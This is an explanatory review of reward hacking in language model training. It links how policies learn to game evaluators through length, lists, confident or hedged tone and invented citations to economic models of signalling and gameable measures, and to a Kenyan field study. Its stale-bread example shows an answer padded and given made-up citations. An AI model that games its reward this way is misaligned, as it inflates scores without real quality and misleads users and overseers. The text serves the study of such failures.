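# Reward hacking through output features that are cheap to change and weakly tied to quality

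## How a policy comes to exploit an output feature

Reward hacking is a training failure in which an AI system raises its score without getting correspondingly better at the task the score is meant to measure. In language models it often takes a mild form. Answers become longer, use more bullet points, sound more confident or cite more sources, and they score higher without being more correct or useful. Length, formatting, tone and number of citations are features of an answer, meaning properties that someone could measure without knowing whether the answer is good.

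One common explanation is that policies exploit these features because they are cheap to produce. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that producing surface features is "cheaper than improving latent reasoning", so training moves towards them. They call verbosity a "low-cost pathway" to high scores. Economists make a similar point about people in signalling theory. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves "cheap" undefined, and the survey offers it as an interpretation of existing results. Testing it requires some understanding of how training works and what "cheap" could mean for a language model.

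### From preferences to a reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Researchers call a model in training a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The base policy is the model before that training. An evaluator scores the answers. It may be a person, a program that checks mathematical results, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's preferences.

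The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took its familiar form in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. From these OpenAI trained the reward model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the difference between two numbers stands for the odds that a person would choose one answer over the other:

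P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

In the Bradley–Terry model of preference, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities the same.

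A reward model is trained on the outcome of each comparison but not the reason for it. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a network that rewards length may fit the data about as well as one that rewards content. More data of the same kind may not distinguish the two, because many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Accuracy figures do not distinguish them either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time, so a reward model could rely considerably on length and still have normal accuracy.

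### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows large when the policy often writes things that the base policy would hardly ever write. Lambert (2025), whose textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a revision from November 2026, reports that most RLHF implementations use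 this penalty. It is not universal, and its protection may be modest: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their setting it did little that stopping the training early would not have done.

The algorithm raises the probability of whole high-scoring answers rather than individual features, so any feature those answers share becomes more common. If the high-scoring answers happened to be long, later answers get longer.

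Best-of-N sampling applies the same pressure without changing the policy. The system draws N answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen answer can only have features that the base policy produced in at least one of the N samples.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) changes the policy by comparing answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that answer. If the evaluator accepts one answer in a group of eight and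 rejects the rest, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six gets only about 0.5. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A feature therefore spreads under GRPO when only some answers in a group have it and those answers score higher than the others.

### Which cases count as hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a true reward function and a stand-in hackable if some change of policy raises the value under the stand-in but lowers it under the true function. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but earns reward only for the attic. The reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the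 owner would prefer the reverse. If the learner can adopt any policy, a pair is unhackable only when one function is constant or both rank all policies identically. Almost any evaluator of written answers is hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot identify which features are at risk of being exploited.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later defined reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with true reward across the base policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave true reward lower than the base policy's. The first condition excludes cases where someone rewarded the exact opposite of the goal, and the second separates hacking from merely mediocre results. The definition also fits how people choose evaluators, since they adopt a measure because it works on the behaviour they have seen.

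For surface features, it is slightly too strict to count only cases where quality falls below its starting point. If a policy's answers double in length but stay equally useful, their quality has not fallen, yet most people would say the policy has gamed the score. It is more useful here to define reward hacking more broadly, as raising the evaluator's score without a corresponding gain in quality, or at the expense of quality, where quality means what the people who train the model want from an answer.

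### One answer, altered five ways

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale, and the base policy writes, "Bread goes stale because it dries out." This is a common belief and mostly wrong. The main cause is that starch in the crumb, which took up water in the oven, slowly recrystallises and stiffens. Correcting the explanation would improve the answer, but other features of the answer are easier to change. The two researchers in the last row are invented.

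| Alteration | Altered answer | What a better answer would take |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | "Bread goes stale because it dries out. As time passes the loaf loses moisture, and with less moisture the bread is drier. Dry bread is what we call stale." | Using the extra room to explain what happens to the starch, which requires knowing it |
| As a list | "Causes of stale bread: (a) loss of moisture; (b) drying out." | Separating processes that really differ, such as the stiffening crumb and the crust that softens as it draws water from the crumb |
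| More confident | "Bread goes stale because it dries out. There is no doubt about this." | Checking the claim first, for instance against the fact that a loaf in a sealed bag goes stale too |
| Hedged | "Bread may go stale partly because it dries out, though other factors could play a role." | Naming the other factors and saying which matters most |
| With citations | "Bread goes stale because it dries out, as studies by Hale and by Moreno have shown." | Finding real studies of staling, reading them and correcting the answer to match |

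A few stock phrases are enough to produce everything in the middle column, while the right-hand column requires knowledge of starch or actual checking. An evaluator with no knowledge of starch has little besides the features to judge by.

The hedged version is closer to the truth than the original, because drying does play some part. Had the plain answer been correct, the same hedge would have made it worse. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the faults of InstructGPT. Any measured effect of hedging on quality is therefore an average over one set of questions and may not hold for another.

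### Cost, weight and tie to quality

Whether training pushes a policy into one of these alterations depends on three things: how hard it is for training to change the feature, how much the evaluator's score changes when only that feature changes, and how much the answer's quality changes when only that feature changes.

The condition matters because features are often correlated. Longer answers usually contain more, so a plain correlation between length and score mixes credit for length with credit for content. Lamparth and colleagues formally define the last two quantities. They define a reward's reliance on a set of features by the coefficients of the best linear fit, and they call a feature spurious if it provides no further information about true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Both definitions are relative to a particular collection of answers, and both control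 only for the features that someone thought to list. Editing one feature of an answer and scoring it again comes closer to measuring what the definitions are meant to capture, but it is not always possible to change one feature alone. For example, it is hard to make an answer much longer without adding content.

A policy comes to exploit a feature only if the feature is easy to change, changing it raises the score, and the higher score doesn't reflect a better answer. A policy could easily switch from "colour" to "color", but training won't encourage the switch if spelling doesn't affect the score. Stating the units in a physics answer is also easy, and an evaluator may well reward it, but this improves the answer, so the training has worked as intended. Lambert mentions reward models that, because of quirks in how they were built, give high scores to repetitions of rare tokens (tokens are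 the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Those scores don't reflect quality, but a policy that never writes such a string is never rewarded for it and so doesn't learn to exploit the flaw.

How easy a feature is to change matters relative to how easy it is to answer correctly, since correct answers also raise the score. Answering correctly is easy on questions the policy already gets right in half of its attempts, so the argument about easily changed features applies most strongly where correct answers are rare.

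### What cost can mean

The simplest measure of how easily a policy can change a feature is how often the base policy already shows it, known as the feature's propensity. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, observe that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. They looked for 14 kinds of degenerate answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or the bare words "Thought process:", and found only 19 examples among 174,760 answers from their base policy. Length is at the other extreme, because any group of samples will contain longer and shorter answers to compare.

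A second measure is how far the policy must move, in KL divergence, to show the feature regularly. Gao and colleagues suggest viewing KL as "a resource to be spent", and several results fit that view. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL budget, up to a limit set by the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, beyond which further movement brings no real improvement. A small budget does not protect against surface features, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, found that models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length. This would be expected if length is among the features that take the least KL to change.

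KL is still an imperfect way to penalise changes to a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-N did for the same amount of optimisation, so KL values cannot be compared across methods. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and that other changes add KL without raising the score.

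The third sense, which is closest to everyday usage, is how much knowledge or computation the change requires. A policy can add a hedge to any sentence, but it can explain why bread goes stale only if it has the facts about starch or can look them up. Lambert observes that a few thousand training examples can change a model substantially and raise its results on chat benchmarks, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. This supports the idea that style is easier to change than competence. Lambert rejects the stronger claim that training after the initial phase teaches only style, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also improve a model's reasoning.

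The three senses can conflict, as they do for length. Each extra token takes another pass through the network, so a long answer uses more computation than a short one, and the operator pays for it. The policy's objective contains the score and perhaps a KL penalty, but no term for the cost of computation. Even the KL penalty need not grow with length, because it is summed over tokens, and padding that the base policy would have written with the same probability adds nothing to the sum.

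Length carries no penalty for the policy unless the designers add one to the training. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted four or eight points from the reward for every hundred tokens. Lambert describes a cruder practice, in which developers cap the length of answers and penalise those that hit the cap. The algorithm can also unintentionally favour long failed answers over short ones. Standard GRPO averages its updates over the tokens in each answer, so a long failed answer receives a weaker correction per token than a short one.

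### The question to test

One way to test whether we can predict which feature a policy will exploit is to list features before training and measure how easily the policy can change each one, how much weight the evaluator gives it, and how closely it is tied to quality. The measurements have to come first because, once a policy has started padding its answers, anyone can say that padding must have been easy to change, and no result could prove that explanation wrong. The test should also compare these measurements with simpler predictors. If the evaluator's weight alone, or the policy's propensity to produce a feature alone, identifies the exploited feature just as well, then the other measurements add nothing.

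During training, a feature becomes easier to produce as the policy produces it more often. The weight the evaluator gives the feature can also shift, because the policy's answers move away from the ones used to measure that weight. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of hacking around this kind of breakdown. Measurements of the base policy may therefore predict the first feature to be exploited better than they predict later ones.

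## What economics says about cheap signals and gameable measures

The idea that cheap signals are unreliable comes from economics, where researchers have long studied people who try to look good to an evaluator. In their models, cost means the money, time or effort a person gives up to change a signal, measured in the same units as the reward. The results are more specific than that idea suggests, and cheapness alone explains fairly little about whether a signal is reliable.

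### Why a signal has to cost weak candidates more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Weak applicants produce 1 and strong applicants produce 2. Both can acquire education, which in this example does not affect their productivity. Reaching education level e costs a weak applicant e and a strong applicant e/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else.

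A weak applicant keeps 2 − e by meeting the requirement and 1 by ignoring it, so weak applicants ignore it if the required level is above 1. A strong applicant keeps 2 − e/2 by meeting it, which is more than 1 as long as the level is below 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive turns out to be true. If education cost both groups e, they would make the same choice, so no level would separate them.

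| Required level | Weak applicant keeps (cost e) | Strong applicant keeps (cost e/2) | Strong applicant keeps if the cost is also e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2, so meets it | 1.6, so meets it | 1.2, so meets it |
| 1.5 | 0.5, so ignores it | 1.25, so meets it | 0.5, so ignores it |
| 2.2 | −0.2, so ignores it | 0.9, so ignores it | −0.2, so ignores it |

To separate weak applicants from strong ones, a signal has to cost weak applicants more than the raise is worth to them. It may cost strong applicants very little, provided their costs are low enough by comparison, so the frequent summary "signals must be costly" is not quite right. If each unit of education costs a weak applicant a₁ and a strong applicant a₂, the levels that separate them run from 1/a₁ to 1/a₂. When a unit costs both groups 10, education is expensive but doesn't help the employer distinguish them. When a unit costs them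 0.02 and 0.01, it is almost free, yet any required level between 50 and 100 separates the groups.

A signal can separate strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the weak ones more, but that difference is not always enough. If applicants can buy only one or three units of education, weak applicants will still buy one, and three cost strong applicants more than they gain. Spence also distinguished signals from what he called indices, which are features that applicants cannot change, such as age. A feature that people could change acts like an index when changing it costs far more than it brings in, as in his example of owning a house when applying for a loan.

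A requirement can also persist when meeting it says nothing about quality. Suppose half the applicants are weak, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone gets the education, since 1.5 − 0.4 is more than 1. The employer then finds that educated applicants produce 1.5 on average, as expected, so it has no reason to drop the rule. All the applicants would be better off if the employer paid everyone 1.5 without requiring education. Citations in written answers could likewise remain a requirement without indicating quality if nearly every answer had them and evaluators marked down the few that did not.

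The stale-bread answer shows how Spence's condition applies to text. Adding "as studies by Hale and by Moreno have shown" is equally easy for a writer who understands starch and for one who doesn't, so the number of citations doesn't indicate whether the writer knows the subject. If the evaluator looks up the studies and checks that they support the claim, a writer who has read the literature has an advantage, so how informative a feature is depends on what the evaluator checks.

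### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Spence's employer wants to identify good workers. Employers also want to motivate the workers they have, which raises a different problem when they can measure only some parts of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the test. Piece rates in a factory can similarly lead workers to produce more units of lower quality or neglect the machines.

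In economists' terms the employer is the principal and the worker is the agent. The agent divides effort among tasks at a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. Suppose the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all. The best bonus for a unit of effort on the measured task is then

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of another unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and s is how much unmeasured effort the agent withdraws for each extra unit of measured effort. If teaching basic skills is worth 3 and teaching people to think is worth 2, and the teacher withdraws half a unit of the second for each extra unit of the first, the best bonus is 2. If the teacher withdraws one and a half units, it is zero. The tasks can also help each other, which makes s negative. When each extra unit of basic skills brings half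 a unit more of thinking skills with it, the bonus should rise to 4.

In an extreme case, the principal should pay no bonus. A homeowner can easily measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who does not mind risk, if the two kinds of effort compete fully and a job done without care is worthless. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks. In their model, the principal can also restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. Capping the length of a language model's answers is one such restriction.

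George Baker's 1992 model concerns measures that diverge from the goal. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent acts in different circumstances, and the measure assigns the wrong credit to actions in some of them. The agent therefore puts effort into the wrong situations, and the principal's best response is to weaken the incentive. Hedging fits this description well because it improves some answers and spoils others. If raters reward hedges everywhere, a policy gains by hedging everywhere, even if hedged answers were better on average in the data the raters first saw. A measure's usefulness as an incentive depends on whether actions that raise it also raise the value in the same circumstances.

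### Unequal ability to game a measure

Gaming can also damage the information in a measure. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give the example of a search engine that ranks websites by a score their owners can inflate. They write the score as

x = η + mβγ

where η is the score a site would have if its owner did nothing to inflate it, γ is the owner's ability to game the score, m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general, and β is how strongly the ranking responds to it. The search engine wants to recover η.

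When m and β are both 1, a site with a natural score of 5 and a gaming ability of 3 shows a score of 8. A better site, with a natural score of 6 and an ability of 1, shows 7 and ranks below it. If the search engine lowers β to 0.3, owners have less reason to game, the scores become 5.9 and 6.3, and the better site ranks first. If both owners had an ability of 2, the scores with β at 1 would be 7 and 8, and the search engine could subtract 2 from each to recover the natural scores. In this model, gaming destroys information only because some owners are better at it than others.

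Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, and natural scores and gaming abilities each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. A naive designer, who fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed it, sets β, the strength of the search engine's response to the score, to 1. A designer who keeps refitting the rule as behaviour changes settles at about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it produces. A designer who can commit to a rule in advance does best with a β of about 0.59. With the best choice of constant, their formula gives an expected squared error of 0.29 for this rule, 0.32 for the refitted rule and 1 for the naive rule, which is the same error as ignoring the score altogether.

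The best rule looks too cautious because a regression on the data it generates would recommend a β of about 0.74. It still does better than the rule with a β of 0.68, which fits its own data as well as possible. Lowering β slightly from 0.68 makes the fit only a little worse, but it reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably more informative. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several measures should reduce the weight most on those that people can most easily manipulate.

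A reward model trained only on the base policy's answers resembles the naive rule, and retraining it on each new policy's answers resembles refitting. If the parallel holds, even a carefully retrained reward model would give too much weight to features such as length.

The result depends on what the designer wants to know. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes make behaviour reveal less about natural actions and more about gaming ability. That helps the designer if gaming ability predicts something useful. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on Brazil, compares similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between high-income and low-income students was wider on the entrance exam, consistent with wealthy students preparing for it, yet its scores were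 more informative about how students later did at college. Frankel and Kartik's 2021 model allows for such cases. With m at 1 and the two traits uncorrelated, the advice to hold back reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to predict.

### When scoring well requires real improvement

A student can raise an exam score by studying as well as by gaming the exam. Frankel and Kartik assume that all effort to raise a score is gaming, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for both. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features.

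In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. They don't give numbers, so suppose a unit of effort adds 2 points to each mark if spent studying, 3 points to the test if spent cheating, or 3 points to the homework if spent looking up answers. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating adds 3 points to it and studying adds 2, so the student cheats. If the teacher changes only the weights, so that the test and homework each count for half, studying still adds 2 points but either shortcut adds only 1.5, so the student studies.

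Changing the weights does not always help. If each shortcut added 5 points, a student could split one unit of effort between the two and gain 2.5 points on each mark. Studying would add only 2 points to each, so the shortcuts would win under any weights the teacher might choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage the desired effort exactly when people cannot get better features by putting that effort elsewhere. If any scoring rule that rewards higher features can encourage it, a weighted sum can too.

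They also doubt that keeping the rule secret protects it reliably, since people can work it out from the decisions it produces. This applies especially to a policy, which receives a score for every training answer.

The classroom result changes what "cheap" should mean for language models. How easily a model can add a list or a citation matters less than whether some combination of easy changes can raise every score as much as a better answer would. An evaluator that scores explanations, checks facts and reads the cited sources is harder to game because the same knowledge helps with all three, while a policy would need a separate trick for each and may not be able to find them all.

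### A distortion index for reward models

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task model directly to AI training. Its main result rests on four axioms: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. A fifth axiom, about combinations of tools, supports a separate argument that reward hacking gets worse as agents receive more tools.

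Each quality dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, which is how much the principal values it, and each measured dimension also has an evaluator's weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it cared about a mixture of the two:

effective weight = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

For an unmeasured dimension, only the second part remains. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evaluation drives more of the agent's behaviour. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, and a production function with diminishing returns turns effort on each into quality. Under these assumptions, Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the principal would want, and that total quality is therefore lower than it could be. The proof is sound and allows the dimensions to have different production functions, but it does not show where most of the diverted effort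 will go.

They propose a distortion index for this, the evaluator's effective weight divided by the true weight. They suggest calculating it before deployment, using the reward model's gradients to find the effective weights and experts or user studies to find the true ones. They state that if all dimensions have the same production function, the agent puts more effort into dimensions with a higher index.

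This is incorrect. Suppose two measured dimensions have true weights of 4 and 1 and effective weights of 2 and 1.5. (Evaluator's weights of 4/3 and 5/3 with λ at 0.75 produce these figures.) The index is 0.5 for the first dimension and 1.5 for the second, so the second should receive more effort. But with equal production functions, effort follows the effective weight. If quality is the square root of effort, 64% of the effort spent on these two goes to the first and 36% to the second, whereas the principal would have preferred 94% and 6%. The index correctly shows that effort has moved towards the second dimension, but it doesn't show which dimension gets more. The mistake comes from a step in the proof that treats the true weights as equal. Adding an unmeasured third dimension, as the model requires, does not change the order of the first two.

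Wang and Huang also state that a measured dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1. This does not hold when another dimension is much more distorted. Suppose three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, the evaluator gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 10 but does not measure the third, and λ is 0.5. The first dimension then has an index of 1.5. With square-root production, it gets about 7% of the effort, far below the one-third share the principal would want, because the second dimension gets nearly all the effort.

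The index also leaves out how hard each feature is to produce. Wang and Huang introduce production functions partly to capture the fact that "formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive", but the index doesn't include them. In their second remark on the result, they concede that the ranking may change when production functions differ, and suggest checking this case by case. The ranking therefore can't be used to test whether output features that are easier to change are more likely to be exploited, because it assumes that all features are equally easy to change.

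In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a cheap feature could be defined as one that responds strongly to reward. When tasks do not interact, how much effort an extra unit of reward produces depends on how fast the cost of further effort rises. Suppose the cost of another unit of formatting rises by 0.5 with each unit already done, and the cost of another unit of accuracy rises by 6. A reward of 1 per unit then produces two units of formatting, and a reward of 3 per unit produces half a unit of accuracy. Formatting changes four times as much as accuracy, even though accuracy earns three times the reward per unit.

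The index also works poorly for features with almost no tie to quality. It divides by the true weight, so it becomes very large as that weight approaches zero, even for a feature that the evaluator barely rewards and the agent would barely pursue, and it is undefined at zero. Wang and Huang explain padding as a case in which the principal prefers concise answers, but that would give length a negative true weight, and their model requires every true weight to be positive. They also leave experimental tests of the index to future work. These problems are a reason to keep separate measurements of the evaluator's weight, the ease of change and the tie to quality.

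### Where a trained policy differs from a worker

All these models describe an agent that weighs rewards against costs, which a policy in training need not do.

A policy's lack of intention is a smaller problem for applying these economic models than it seems. Spence remarked that someone acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling". The applicant only has to respond to the wages on offer. Wang and Huang likewise require only that an agent behave as if it maximised some mixture of weights. Training can select for such behaviour even if the policy has no plan to deceive the evaluator.

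The lack of cost is more serious. Training usually puts no cost on the policy's effort, and a KL penalty is a different kind of cost. But economic models don't always need an explicit cost of effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that an agent who pays for each unit of effort behaves just like one with a suitable fixed budget and no cost, and training runs do have limits on their length and on how far the policy may move. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that costs in principal-agent models can also represent what an agent is unable to do. Its own model expresses such limits as constraints on which combinations of outputs an AI system can produce.

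Even so, Spence's mechanism does not carry over to a trained policy. His weak applicants avoid education because it would take their own money and effort. A policy without any information about starch can cite Hale and Moreno without giving anything up. It will leave such citations out only if the evaluator's checks lower the score for them, or if limits on what it can write make them rare in the first place.

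The strong and weak senders are also harder to identify. One policy writes all the answers, so the natural comparison is between questions it can answer and questions it cannot. A feature is then informative if it is easier for the policy to produce on questions it can answer. A derivation that a program can verify meets this condition much better than a confident tone does. The same comparison matters for Frankel and Kartik's result. If a policy pads every answer to a question equally, an evaluator that compares those answers loses no information, but users still have to read the padding. The designer in Frankel and Kartik's model cares only about judging accurately, but a developer also cares about the answers themselves.

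Holmstrom and Milgrom's main prediction, that rewarding one task draws effort away from others, also needs care when applied to a policy. In their example, a teacher neglects creative thinking because test preparation takes up the time. But a policy can add bullet points to an explanation without losing any ability to explain the subject. Surface features reduce quality only if they compete with it for a limited resource, such as space in the answer or the permitted distance from the base policy. Otherwise the score rises and quality stays the same, which is a milder outcome than the multi-task model predicts.

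Finally, these economic models mostly describe where behaviour settles, and they assume that agents can find their best option. A policy in training may never produce the shortcut that would be optimal in equilibrium, as with the degenerate answers that Lyu and colleagues could hardly find. Two features may also reach the same level of exaggeration at very different speeds, so a developer who stops training early will mostly see the faster one.

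## Field studies of people whose signals were gamed or became cheap

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer of a score already knows how easily people can inflate it. A real designer has to find out, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did in Kenya for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They paid 1,557 people to change their phone habits, estimated in US cents the money and trouble it took to change each habit, and built a scoring rule that allowed for those costs.

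### Paying people to change one habit at a time

Many lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone records to decide who gets a small loan, which gives borrowers a reason to learn which habits raise their limits. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent months working out one lender's rule with 30 SIM cards and then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money themselves, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income.

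In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received the same payment, regardless of how they had used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a random reward, or occasionally a deduction, for a single habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. In the last weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as, for example, a high earner, with the payment set by a scoring rule that used at most three habits.

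The researchers assumed quadratic costs, as in the earlier example of formatting and accuracy, so each further call or text costs more than the last. Making d more calls than usual costs a person ½cd², so a reward of β cents per call produces d = β/c extra calls. They estimated c at 0.48 for outgoing calls, so a reward of one cent per call should produce about two extra calls a week. For outgoing texts they estimated c at 0.035, so one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week.

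With several habits, the costs form a matrix C with a row and a column for each habit. The diagonal entries are the values of c for the separate habits. The other entries capture how changing one habit makes another easier or harder to change. For example, a reward for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call back. The solution has the same form as before, with the inverse of the matrix in place of division by c:

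x = x₀ + C⁻¹β

Here x₀ lists a person's natural habits, x lists their habits under the rule, and β gives the reward for each habit. Björkegren and colleagues could estimate few of the off-diagonal entries precisely, so they set all of these entries to zero.

People also differ in how easily they can change their habits. The model divides the costs shared by everyone by each person's gaming ability, γ. The person at the 90th percentile of γ found it about twice as easy to change habits as the person at the 10th. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it only 9% easier than the rest, so most of the variation came from something the researchers had not recorded.

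The data fit these assumptions fairly well. People responded roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although they seemed to respond less to deductions.

### What the habits cost

Outgoing calls cost less to change than incoming calls (0.48 versus 1.11). Texts cost less than either, and their direction hardly mattered (0.035 for sending and 0.037 for receiving), possibly because it is easy to get a friend to text back.

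Simple measures were easier to change than complex ones. The August 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated cost of changing each of 64 habits. The cost is 0.03 for the number of texts sent and 28 for the variation in that number from one weekday to the next. These figures exaggerate the difference, because one unit of variation is not comparable to one text. The largest costs run into the billions and probably mean only that the researchers detected no response, since their method pushes uncertain estimates towards "impossible to change".

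A habit's power to predict income or intelligence was a poor guide to how hard it was to change. For example, the phone's average battery level was among the best predictors but was easy to change.

### A scoring rule that expects to be gamed

The researchers built their rule in four steps:

1. They averaged each person's habits over the control weeks to estimate x₀.
2. They compared these averages with the weeks in which the app rewarded a single habit, and looked for the costs that best explained the changes. Because the app assigned rewards at random, differences between people could not systematically distort the comparison.
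3. They recorded how far each person's response differed from the model's prediction, which gave them a distribution of gaming ability.
4. They chose the constant α and the weights β that minimise the average of (y − α − β·(x₀ + γC⁻¹β))², drawing values of γ from that distribution.

Here y is the payment a person should receive given their true income or other characteristic. A standard rule instead minimises the average of (y − α − β·x₀)², which assumes that habits will not change. A penalty also limited both kinds of rule to three habits.

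In the extra term, gaming one habit raises the score by γβ²/c, because a person gains β for each extra action and performs γβ/c of them. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm comes from unobserved differences in γ, which add noise to the scores. Halving a weight cuts that noise to a quarter, so it is worth sharply reducing the weights on habits that are easy to change, even if some information is lost.

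The rules for predicting income illustrate the effect. The formula gives the expected changes and gains below for a person with a γ of 1.

| Habit | Cost c | Weight in the standard rule (cents) | Expected change per week | Expected gain in payment (cents) | Weight in the cost-aware rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 1.3 more | 0.8 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | 11.3 fewer | 4.5 | −0.107 |
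| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 1.8 more | 0.1 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | none | 0 | −0.121 |

Texts account for more than four-fifths of the expected gain from gaming the standard rule, even though a call has a larger weight than a text. Someone who looked only at the weights would have expected people to exploit calls. Looking only at cost would also have been misleading, because received texts are almost as easy to change as sent ones but carry so little weight that gaming them is hardly worthwhile. The quantity β²/c also doesn't depend on the unit in which a habit is counted, whereas β and c both do.

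Retraining is the usual alternative to modelling how hard each habit is to change. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which half the people could change their habits ten times as easily as the other half. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on ungamed data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Each retraining overcorrected, so the rules alternated between relying on the easiest habit to change and ignoring it, and after a thousand rounds the error was still above 1,000. The rule that modelled difficulty had an error of about 7. The researchers chose this example to show a large effect. In simulations with the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as modelling difficulty after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and considerably for intelligence.

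### What happened when people saw the rules

In the last weeks, some participants learned only what the app was trying to predict, while others also saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings. Björkegren and colleagues compared the payments with what people should have received. The typical error (root mean square) of the standard rules was $3.78 when participants did not know the rules and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23%. The cost-aware rules had an error of $4.13 after disclosure, 9.3% above the undisclosed standard rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the paper, put that difference at about 8%. The cost-aware rules' error after disclosure was about 11% higher than their own undisclosed error of $3.71.

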